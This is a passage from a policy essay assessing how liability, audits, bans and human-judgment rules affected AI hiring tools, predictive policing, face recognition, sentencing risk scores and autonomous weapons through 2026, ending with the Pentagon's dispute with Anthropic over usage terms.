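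Workday's strongest evidence is that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that had switched on the AI features and from those that had not. So although a long run of rejections was enough to get Mobley's case started, it can't show that the software caused them. A fair test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded with the features on and off. The plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data they obtained didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

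### If nobody made the decision

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. Employers could say they relied on the software's grades. SCHUFA had made an argument similar to Workday's about its credit scores, and the EU's top court rejected it.

If an American court accepted Workday's account, employers would remain liable for disparate impact. That claim depends on the effect of an employer's practice, regardless of who wrote the software or whether anyone knew about the problem. But Mobley would have to bring more than 100 separate cases, and many would involve too few applicants to rule out chance. A company with a tenth of the applicants in the earlier example might advance 20 of 80 white applicants and 7 of 40 Black applicants. The ratio would be 0.70, slightly worse than before,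 but chance alone could easily produce it. The supplier's combined data might show the same bias clearly even if no single customer's data did.

Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical supplier that knowingly sells a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination unless the supplier was liable as an agent.

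Workday's argument has some force in individual cases. If a recruiter never looked at an applicant's grade, the grade can't have kept that person from getting the job. The definition of the collective requires only that the employer received the result, not that anyone used it.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was meant to expose bias in automated hiring tools before anyone sued. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use these tools must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so the city allows an employer to keep using a tool that scores 0.4,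 although the employer could face a federal discrimination claim.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students spent up to 30 minutes per employer in late 2023 looking for audit reports and notices to candidates, as a job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

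Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A score meets that test if the employer uses nothing else, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the software's score at 40 percent, and experience and education at 30 percent each, needs an audit. Another employer could use the same software without an audit by weighting the score and experience at 35 percent each and education at 30, because the score would no longer outweigh every other criterion. Employers make this judgement themselves, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

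An employer with a bad result has good reason to use this discretion. A violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help plaintiffs in a much larger discrimination case. The published audits are consistent with employers withholding bad results. Only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Gerchick et al. (2025) had found only 44 audit reports by November 2024.

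The city relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the law's first two years. It found that the city had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The city had received two complaints. When auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, staff directed only three to the right place. The city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

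### Newer state rules

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order doesn't prevent private lawsuits such as Mobley's, and several states have meanwhile added their own rules.

- Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.
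- Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim. The state's civil rights commission may take an employer's bias testing into account but doesn't have to. Wider duties to inform applicants follow in October 2027.
- California has applied its employment discrimination rules explicitly to automated decision systems since October 2025 and requires employers to keep the related records for four years. Separate privacy rules on automated decisions take effect for employers in January 2027.
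- Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before employers had to comply.

None of these states requires prior permission or bans ranking software. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for recruitment tools, like those for credit scoring, start in December 2027.

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, rely on a different legal theory. According to Mills, they argue that a supplier's applicant profiles and scores fall under consumer-reporting law. If they win, rejected American applicants might be able to see the reports about them and dispute errors, as refused borrowers already can.

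### The verdict on hiring

| Barrier | Verdict to December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' liability for disparate impact | No visible effect | Employers widely use screening tools; *Mobley* has produced no finding on whether the software discriminates |
| Suppliers' liability as agents | Not yet tested | Lin has accepted the theory, but the plaintiffs have not proved their case |
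| Local Law 144 | No visible effect | 18 of 391 employers posted audits |
| Newer state rules | Not yet tested | The earliest took effect in October 2025 |

The threat of lawsuits probably changed some employers' behaviour. *Null Compliance* reports that one company said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting program that had disadvantaged women, but a company has reason to drop a tool that picks the wrong people even without a discrimination law. Neither case shows that employers in general avoided screening software.

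So far, Barocas and Selbst have been right that few claims would succeed. The EEOC settled its first case over algorithmic hiring bias in 2023, but the software in that case rejected every older applicant, which is much easier to prove than a hidden correlation. *Mobley* also fits their point that bias is hard to trace, since the plaintiffs still lack data on age after more than three years. Their main reason for expecting claims to fail was that employers would win by showing that the software predicts job performance. This argument remains untested because *Mobley* has not reached that step.

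A win for the plaintiffs in *Mobley* would leave screening software legal, but a single lawsuit could then cover rejections by hundreds of employers, with far larger damages at stake than in any individual applicant's case. The company that controls the model would have a reason to test it for bias across all its customers and to collect the age and race data the test requires. Suppliers would probably raise prices, ask customers to share the legal risk, or switch off the features most likely to lead to claims.

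Suppliers might also take advantage of Lin's spreadsheet example, in which a supplier that only applies the employer's criteria is not the employer's agent. The safest product to sell would then be a simple filter that leaves the choice and the liability with the customer.

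## Policing: whether courts and bans kept crime prediction and face recognition out

A person whom the police stop because of a computer's output may never learn about the computer, whereas a rejected job applicant at least knows that an employer turned her down. The law also shields public officials from many claims, a protection that private employers lack. The best-known legal writers on police technology in the 2010s did not expect judges to keep it out, so there are few failed predictions that it would be blocked. Policing does have outright bans, however, which are mostly absent from driving, lending and hiring.

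### What legal writers expected

Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police need probable cause to arrest someone but can stop a person briefly on "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard that still requires specific facts. In *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, Ferguson (2012) asked what would happen when one of those facts was a computer's forecast of crime. He pointed out that courts already accepted predictions in the form of informants' tips, drug courier profiles and the reputation of "high crime areas". In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), for example, the Supreme Court upheld the stop of a man who ran from the police in such an area, though it said that being there was not enough by itself. Ferguson concluded that forecasts would have "a significant effect on reasonable suspicion analysis".

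Arcila (2014) agreed that courts would probably accept predictive policing, but feared the results would be bad because Fourth Amendment law already protected too few interests. The American Judges Association's post about the exchange, *Reflecting on Where the Fourth Amendment is Headed* (2014), told judges to expect a lawyer to defend a stop by citing the police department's use of predictive policing.

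Ferguson became more worried but kept the same forecast. Ferguson (2015), in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion*, warned that police could soon pick out suspects from data alone, which would turn reasonable suspicion from a protection against stops into "a means of justifying those same stops". Ferguson (2017), in *Policing Predictive Policing*, wrote that the technology had "far outpaced any legal or political accountability".

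Sonja Starr, a law professor, argued in 2014 that basing sentences on risk scores that count sex or poverty violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. She was making a claim about what the law requires, not predicting that courts would agree.

### Crime prediction in Los Angeles, Santa Cruz and Chicago

Los Angeles and Santa Cruz were early users of PredPol, software that forecasts crime by place. It relies on a pattern called near repeats: after one burglary, another nearby becomes more likely for a while. The model its founders published gives each small square of the city an expected crime rate,

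λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the square's usual daily rate, the sum runs over its past crimes at times tᵢ, θ is the number of further crimes that each crime sets off on average, and ω is how fast the effect fades. Suppose a square usually has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Just after a burglary the rate doubles to 0.04. A week later it is 0.03, and after a month it is almost back to normal. The software ranks the squares, and officers patrol the top ones when they have time.

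This kind of forecast doesn't identify anyone, so no one receives an adverse decision they could challenge. It also gives the officer little information about any person they meet. Even when its risk peaks, the square in the example has about a 4 percent chance of a burglary that day, and most people walking through it are not involved in one.

In trials in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, PredPol's founders and their colleagues found that their model correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 PredPol predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. These results are compatible, because a model can be more accurate than analysts even if nearly all its predictions are wrong.

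Los Angeles also ran a programme called LASER, which scored people. It added five points to a person's score for each of several facts, such as gang membership or being on parole, and one point for each recorded contact with the police. Being stopped could therefore raise a person's score and lead to more stops. In March 2019 the police department's inspector general found that records were inconsistent and that 44 percent of the "chronic offenders" on the lists had at most one arrest for violent crime. The department ended LASER a month later, after long pressure from campaigners. It dropped PredPol in April 2020, and the chief, Michel Moore, said this was because of the cost during the pandemic.

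Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting, as killer or victim. The 2013 version contained 426 people, chosen largely because the police had once arrested them with someone who was later murdered, or with an associate of such a person. In a 2016 evaluation, Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND compared people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. RAND suggested that officers had used the list to find suspects.

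Of Chicago's 405 murder victims in the year RAND studied, three were among the 426 people on the list. That is a murder rate nearly 50 times the city's average, so the list did find people in danger, but the other 402 victims would still have died even if the police had protected everyone on it. Later versions scored hundreds of thousands of people. The police stopped using the scores in November 2019, as federal funding ended. The city's inspector general then criticised the scores as unreliable and objected that they could count arrests that never led to a conviction.

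Of the three cities, only Santa Cruz passed a ban. Its council voted in June 2020 to prohibit predictive policing unless it later found that a tool was scientifically valid and would not perpetuate bias. But the police chief, Andy Mills, had already suspended PredPol in 2017.

| Programme | What it forecast | End | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz, PredPol | Places | Suspended 2017, banned 2020 | The chief's doubts, then politics |
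| Los Angeles, LASER | People and places | April 2019 | Poor records and public pressure |
| Chicago, Strategic Subject List | People | November 2019 | Poor results and the end of funding |
| Los Angeles, PredPol | Places | April 2020 | Cost, according to the chief |

No court ordered any of these programmes to stop. In Pasco County, Florida, however, four residents sued in 2021 after sheriff's deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on a list of likely offenders. The sheriff's office settled in December 2024 for $105,000 and admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights. The visits made the case winnable because they gave the residents a visible injury.

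Ferguson was right that judges would not exclude crime forecasts, but there is little sign that forecasts became important in court. The closest case is probably *United States v. Curry* (2020), in which a federal appeals court rejected a stop that police in Richmond, Virginia, made after hearing gunshots. The judges argued about predictive policing in separate opinions, but the ruling did not depend on a forecast. Ferguson's prediction can't be proved completely wrong, because Ferguson set no date and, in a passage Arcila quotes, was describing predictive policing "in its idealized form". The tools cities bought were far from that ideal.

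### American bans on face recognition

Face recognition software turns a photograph into a list of numbers and searches a database for similar lists. In a retrospective search, the police submit an image of a suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, and get back a ranking of similar faces. Live face recognition checks the face of everyone who passes a camera against a watchlist of wanted people.

In 2019 San Francisco became the first major US city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition, according to Rutgers Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). Oakland, Boston, Portland and others followed. New Orleans banned police use in 2020, after its police department admitted hiding its searches from the city council for years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022).

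Some of the bans were short-lived. Carrier Management (2022) reported that Virginia was about to lift its ban on local police use of face recognition after one year. Virginia's police must now publish details of their use every year, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025). In New Orleans, there had been 67 percent more homicides over two years than over the previous two. The city's police chief wanted the city council to repeal its ban and told reporters that "technology is needed to solve these crimes". The council reversed the ban in July, according to Biometric Update's *US local and state leaders push for police use of facial recognition*.

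Officers also found ways around the rules. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked other police forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that Project NOLA, a private camera network in New Orleans, had been sending officers live alerts, although the city's new ordinance allowed only searches for particular suspects. EPIC's *Project Dystopia* lists six states that bar indiscriminate live face recognition, including Maryland, Utah and Maine.

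There is no comprehensive count of the American police forces that use the technology, according to the Pew Research Center. In a 2024 survey of Michigan's local agencies, 10 percent said they used face recognition and 3 percent said they used AI or other predictive tools, according to News From The States' *Survey*. The survey counted a village force the same as a big city's, so the percentages understate the share of residents whose police use these tools. New York's police, the country's largest force, compare images with arrest and parole photographs, according to the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026).

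Police use of face recognition may soon grow fast. The Standing's *404 Media FOIA report reveals ICE plan to give facial recognition app* (2026) summarises reporting by 404 Media and NPR that about 1,300 local agencies have access to a federal app that checks immigration status by scanning a face. Congress has not passed a general law on police use of the technology. *Facial Recognition Technology* (Greene-Sanders, 2026), a report for Congress, still lists disclosure and testing requirements among the options members could consider.

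### The wrongful arrests in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry image of the thief to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Detectives had then shown a photo lineup that included Williams to a security contractor, who picked him although she had seen the theft only on video.

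The lineup added little independent evidence to the face recognition match. The software searches millions of photographs for the face most like the thief's. If the thief isn't in the database, the top match is an innocent lookalike, and a witness who sees that face alongside five that look less like the thief will tend to choose it. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this "a rigged lineup" and blames it for each of the wrongful arrests that face recognition caused in Detroit. Three such arrests were known when Williams settled with the city, and all three people arrested were Black.

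Williams's suit alleged that the detective misled the judge who issued the warrant by omitting important facts, and that the city had no policy on face recognition or training in its dangers, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) contains no admission of liability but requires the city to follow a new police directive.

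According to the ACLU of Michigan, the agreement says Detroit's police may not arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a lineup that directly follows one. They need independent and reliable evidence against a person before they hold the lineup. Examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable. The city must also train officers and audit every case since 2017 in which it used the technology to get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement until 2028.

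Face recognition software remains legal in Detroit, but the police use it less. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* attributes the drop to stricter rules. One settled lawsuit changed how a large police force used the software, mainly because the lawyers bargained for new procedures as well as money.

### Britain after the *Bridges* ruling

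British police began testing live face recognition in 2016. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him in Cardiff. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, its data protection assessment was deficient, and it had not done enough to check the software for racial or sexual bias. The judges did not find live face recognition unlawful in itself, and they rejected his argument that the force's use of it had been disproportionate.

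The ruling set out what the police needed to fix. They got national guidance on watchlists and locations, and had the National Physical Laboratory test the software. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, adopted a policy in September 2024 that allows live face recognition in three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present.

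Shaun Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged that policy. In February 2024 the cameras had matched Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, and officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The High Court of Justice rejected their case in April 2026, holding in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) that the policy constrained officers enough to fix the defects identified in *Bridges*. The claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate or brought a separate equality claim. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) thinks this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported plans to appeal in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

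Police use of face recognition in England and Wales has grown quickly. By November 2025, 13 forces had used it live, and police were running more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the national database, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Statewatch's *England* (2026) reports that Cambridgeshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley have since started using live face recognition. The government is paying for 40 more camera vans on top of the first ten. In May 2026 the London force used live face recognition at a protest for the first time.

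In the year to September 2025, London's cameras scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). A laboratory had put the false alert rate at no worse than 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 people. At that rate, there would have been about 500 false alerts. None of the ten led to an arrest, but eight of the ten people were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025).

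Ten false matches is a small sample, but the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if 40 percent of the people scanned had been Black, there would be only about a 1 percent chance that eight or more of the ten were Black. The software may not be worse at recognising Black faces, since a watchlist with many Black people on it would also produce more false matches with Black passers-by.

Poor results have not stopped London from expanding live face recognition (LFR) either. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a £320,000 trial by London's rail police that scanned more than 500,000 faces and did not directly lead to any arrests.

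In November 2026 the government promised a specific law on police face recognition and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using it, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). These changes would add a barrier, but they might also speed up deployment, because the 2025 factsheet said the existing rules were so complicated that they limited how confidently forces could use the technology.

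### The European Union's prohibitions

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A country must pass its own law to use these exceptions. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

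British practice would not fit these exceptions. The factsheet credits Suffolk's cameras with five arrests, four for failing to appear in court and one for theft, and neither offence is on the EU's list. The Act classes retrospective searches as high-risk instead of banning them, and the duties for that class have been postponed to December 2027.

The Act also forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It does not ban forecasts of where crime will happen. A list like Chicago's might also be allowed if its makers could show that it was based on facts about actual crimes and only supported an officer's own assessment.

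### Risk scores in court

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing among other things his high score on COMPAS. This commercial tool estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending from their record and their answers to a questionnaire. The company behind COMPAS treated the tool's weights as a trade secret.

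Loomis argued that using the score in his sentencing denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, because he could not test the score's accuracy, the score described a group instead of him, and it took his sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It held that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, that counting sex made the score more accurate, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

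The court did limit how judges may use a score. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can safely stay out of prison or what conditions to set for probation, but not when deciding whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports that contain a score must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have found the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

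So Loomis learned less about his score than American law guarantees to someone denied a credit card because of a scoring model. The limits are also hard to enforce, because a judge can satisfy them by giving other reasons for a sentence, even if the score changed it. A Kansas appeals court was stricter in *State v. Walls* (2017) and held that a defendant was entitled to see his whole risk assessment.

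Voters have been a bigger obstacle than judges. In 2020 Californians rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. The bail industry, whose business the measure threatened, paid for much of the campaign against it, and some civil rights groups opposed it because they distrusted the assessments.

### Why lawsuits are a weak threat

In the United States, qualified immunity shields a police officer from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that such conduct was illegal. Few such cases exist for a new technology, so novelty protects the police, whereas Marchant and Bazzi expected it to hurt the makers of driverless cars. Judges have complete immunity for their rulings, so nobody can sue a judge for relying on a bad risk score.

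A city has no such immunity, but it is not liable just because it employs the officer. The plaintiff has to show that a city policy or custom, or a serious failure to train, caused the violation, so Williams's lawyers stressed that Detroit had neither rules nor training.

If the plaintiff wins, taxpayers usually pay. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, found that officers in 44 large police forces paid 0.02 percent of what plaintiffs received in civil rights cases between 2006 and 2011. At that rate, officers would have contributed $60 of Williams's $300,000.

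Many people never bring a claim because the police don't tell them that software identified them as suspects. Police may write in a report only that investigators identified the suspect, and most American defendants plead guilty before their lawyers can find out how. The *Washington Post* found in 2024 that police in several states routinely failed to disclose face recognition searches to defendants. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that one defendant was entitled to details of the search that had identified him, which his lawyers could request only because they knew about the search.

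Some local laws are meant to fill this gap. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists several ordinances that let residents sue over forbidden surveillance, and three that let courts exclude evidence obtained through it. Excluding evidence may deter the police more than damages do, because it can prevent a conviction.

### The verdict on policing

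| Use and barrier | Verdict to December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crime prediction: courts and liability | No visible effect | Poor results, cost and politics ended the main programmes |
| Crime prediction: Santa Cruz's ban | No visible effect | The police had stopped three years earlier |
| Face recognition: lasting city bans | Blocked | San Francisco's police may not run searches, though some asked other forces to |
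| Face recognition: bans in Virginia and New Orleans | Delayed | Both reversed in 2022 |
| Face recognition: liability in Detroit | Reshaped | New limits on arrests and lineups; fewer searches |
| Face recognition: *Bridges* | Reshaped | Forces wrote stricter policies, then expanded |
| Face recognition: EU prohibition | Not yet tested | In force since February 2025, with exceptions that depend on national laws |
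| Risk scores: due process | Reshaped | *Loomis* allowed the scores with warnings and limits |

San Francisco banned even face recognition searches whose results a person would check, so "blocked" means something different there than it did for driverless taxis in New York. In Britain and Detroit, the law let police keep using the software but changed what officers must do before acting on a match. None of these legal systems lets a machine arrest or sentence anyone, but there is no evidence that any police force or court wanted that, so the law deserves little credit for preventing it.

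## Warfare: whether the need for a responsible human kept machines from choosing targets

Navies have let machines open fire on incoming missiles since about 1980. Some American officials predicted that their own forces would not hand the decision to kill to a machine, and other people expected states to ban autonomous weapons by treaty. These predictions are easy to confuse with a moral argument made by philosophers and human rights lawyers: armies should not use such weapons because nobody could fairly answer for their mistakes.

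### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for learning machines in general. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is the best-known application of the idea to war. Sparrow imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow's premise was that an army may fight only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He then considered who could be held responsible for the aircraft's attack.

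The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes attack the wrong target, and because it learns from experience, they can't foresee everything it will do. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander decided to send the aircraft but did not pick the column, and the more freedom the aircraft has, the less its choice depends on the commander's orders. Blaming the machine would be pointless, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical because nobody could fairly be held responsible for what it did.

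Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic turned this into a legal argument for a ban in *Mind the Gap* (2015). Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military superior is guilty if subordinates commit crimes that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. *Mind the Gap* argued that the doctrine doesn't fit robots, because a robot can't form the intent that a crime requires and so can't commit one. The commander also might not learn of the attack in time to stop it, and could not punish the robot afterwards.

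### Replies to the argument

Military lawyers such as Michael Schmitt replied that a commander can be guilty even if no subordinate commits a crime. An officer who sends a weapon into a crowded town, knowing it can't tell soldiers from civilians, has personally launched an unlawful attack. This suggests a dilemma for Sparrow, because the commander is responsible either for what a predictable weapon does or for the recklessness of using an unpredictable one.

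The dilemma leaves out weapons that are unpredictable in a single case but reliable on average. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly shoot someone in 10 of every 1,000 encounters, and an autonomous gun does so in 4. A commander who knows both rates and chooses the gun has acted reasonably, so it seems unfair to punish her for the four shootings. It also seems unfair to punish the makers, who disclosed the error rate.

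Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that a gap in responsibility can be tolerable. In their view, engineers and officials have to set an acceptable error rate, and they are to blame if they set it too high or the weapon fails to meet it. If the weapon meets a proper standard, the remaining deaths are like those from a shell that falls short from a cause no one could have found. Sparrow would answer that a shell doesn't choose where to land. The dispute depends on whether a machine that selects the wrong target is doing something more like choosing or malfunctioning. For weapons that follow fixed rules, "malfunctioning" seems the better description, and Sparrow's argument is much weaker.

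Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the weapon does. An army could do this immediately, but it might punish someone who did nothing wrong. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in 2016 that the state should pay for serious harm without anyone having to find a culprit. This would compensate victims, which neither a trial nor an officer's acceptance of blame would do, but a state would have to agree to pay.

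### What officials and others forecast

In March 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, told a *Washington Post* event that "we will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision". He made an exception for tasks that happen too fast for humans to react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He added that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

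General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, told senators in 2017 that it was not reasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". He had the power to act on this advice, and he worried about "a set of robots that we don't know how to control" as much as about the ethics of blame.

Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer, had made the opposite forecast in the army journal *Parameters* in 2001. He expected, without giving a date, that weapons would become "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct, regardless of what generals preferred.

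The campaign for a treaty began in 2013, and most campaigners saw a treaty as a goal rather than a prediction. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set the clearest deadline in 2023, when he urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had forecast that a ban would fail in the subtitle of a 2013 paper, *Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can*.

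### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve every strike, though people often describe it that way. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, then leaving the weapon to find individual targets.

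The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. These definitions put some similar weapons in different classes.

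| What the operator does | Class | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one tank on a screen; the drone finishes the attack after losing its link | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Picks a particular column of tanks; the missile chooses among them | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Tells a drone to attack any tank of one model within an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Switches on a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles, and can stop it | Autonomous, with supervision | No |

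Where the directive requires senior approval, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that it will stay within the time and area its commander intends and that lawyers have reviewed it. The military therefore needs permission in advance, but that permission comes from its own department. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, so Work, who held that post, could make exceptions to his own promise.

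The directive doesn't cover software that recommends targets but isn't part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system and argues that the Pentagon should regulate it as one.

There is little evidence of how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). After the revision, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, called the revision "not a major policy change" and stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to a second Breaking Defense article (2023).

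The directive may still affect how forces use their weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy are operated as semi-autonomous ones only because of policy. The exemption depends on how the weapon is "intended" to function, so a force can avoid the senior review by keeping an operator in charge of selecting targets. A policy change could then make the same weapon autonomous without new hardware.

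### The 2026 order and the dispute with Anthropic

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no reliable public report of a new version. Trump wanted faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers". The order makes commanders accountable, but the duties it lists under accountability concern censorship, surveillance and privacy, not the choice of targets.

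Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month about the danger of a rushed update, asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The Senate's draft defence bill would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what such judgment would involve. The draft would, however, require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

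Under the order, no company may have the power to stop the military from using an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The order names no company, but it followed a public fight with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic's terms did not allow the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use, which would have included autonomous weapons because no American law or directive forbids them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February 2026. He wrote that the best AI systems available were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence. A Pentagon spokesman replied that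 the department did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company set the terms.

Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

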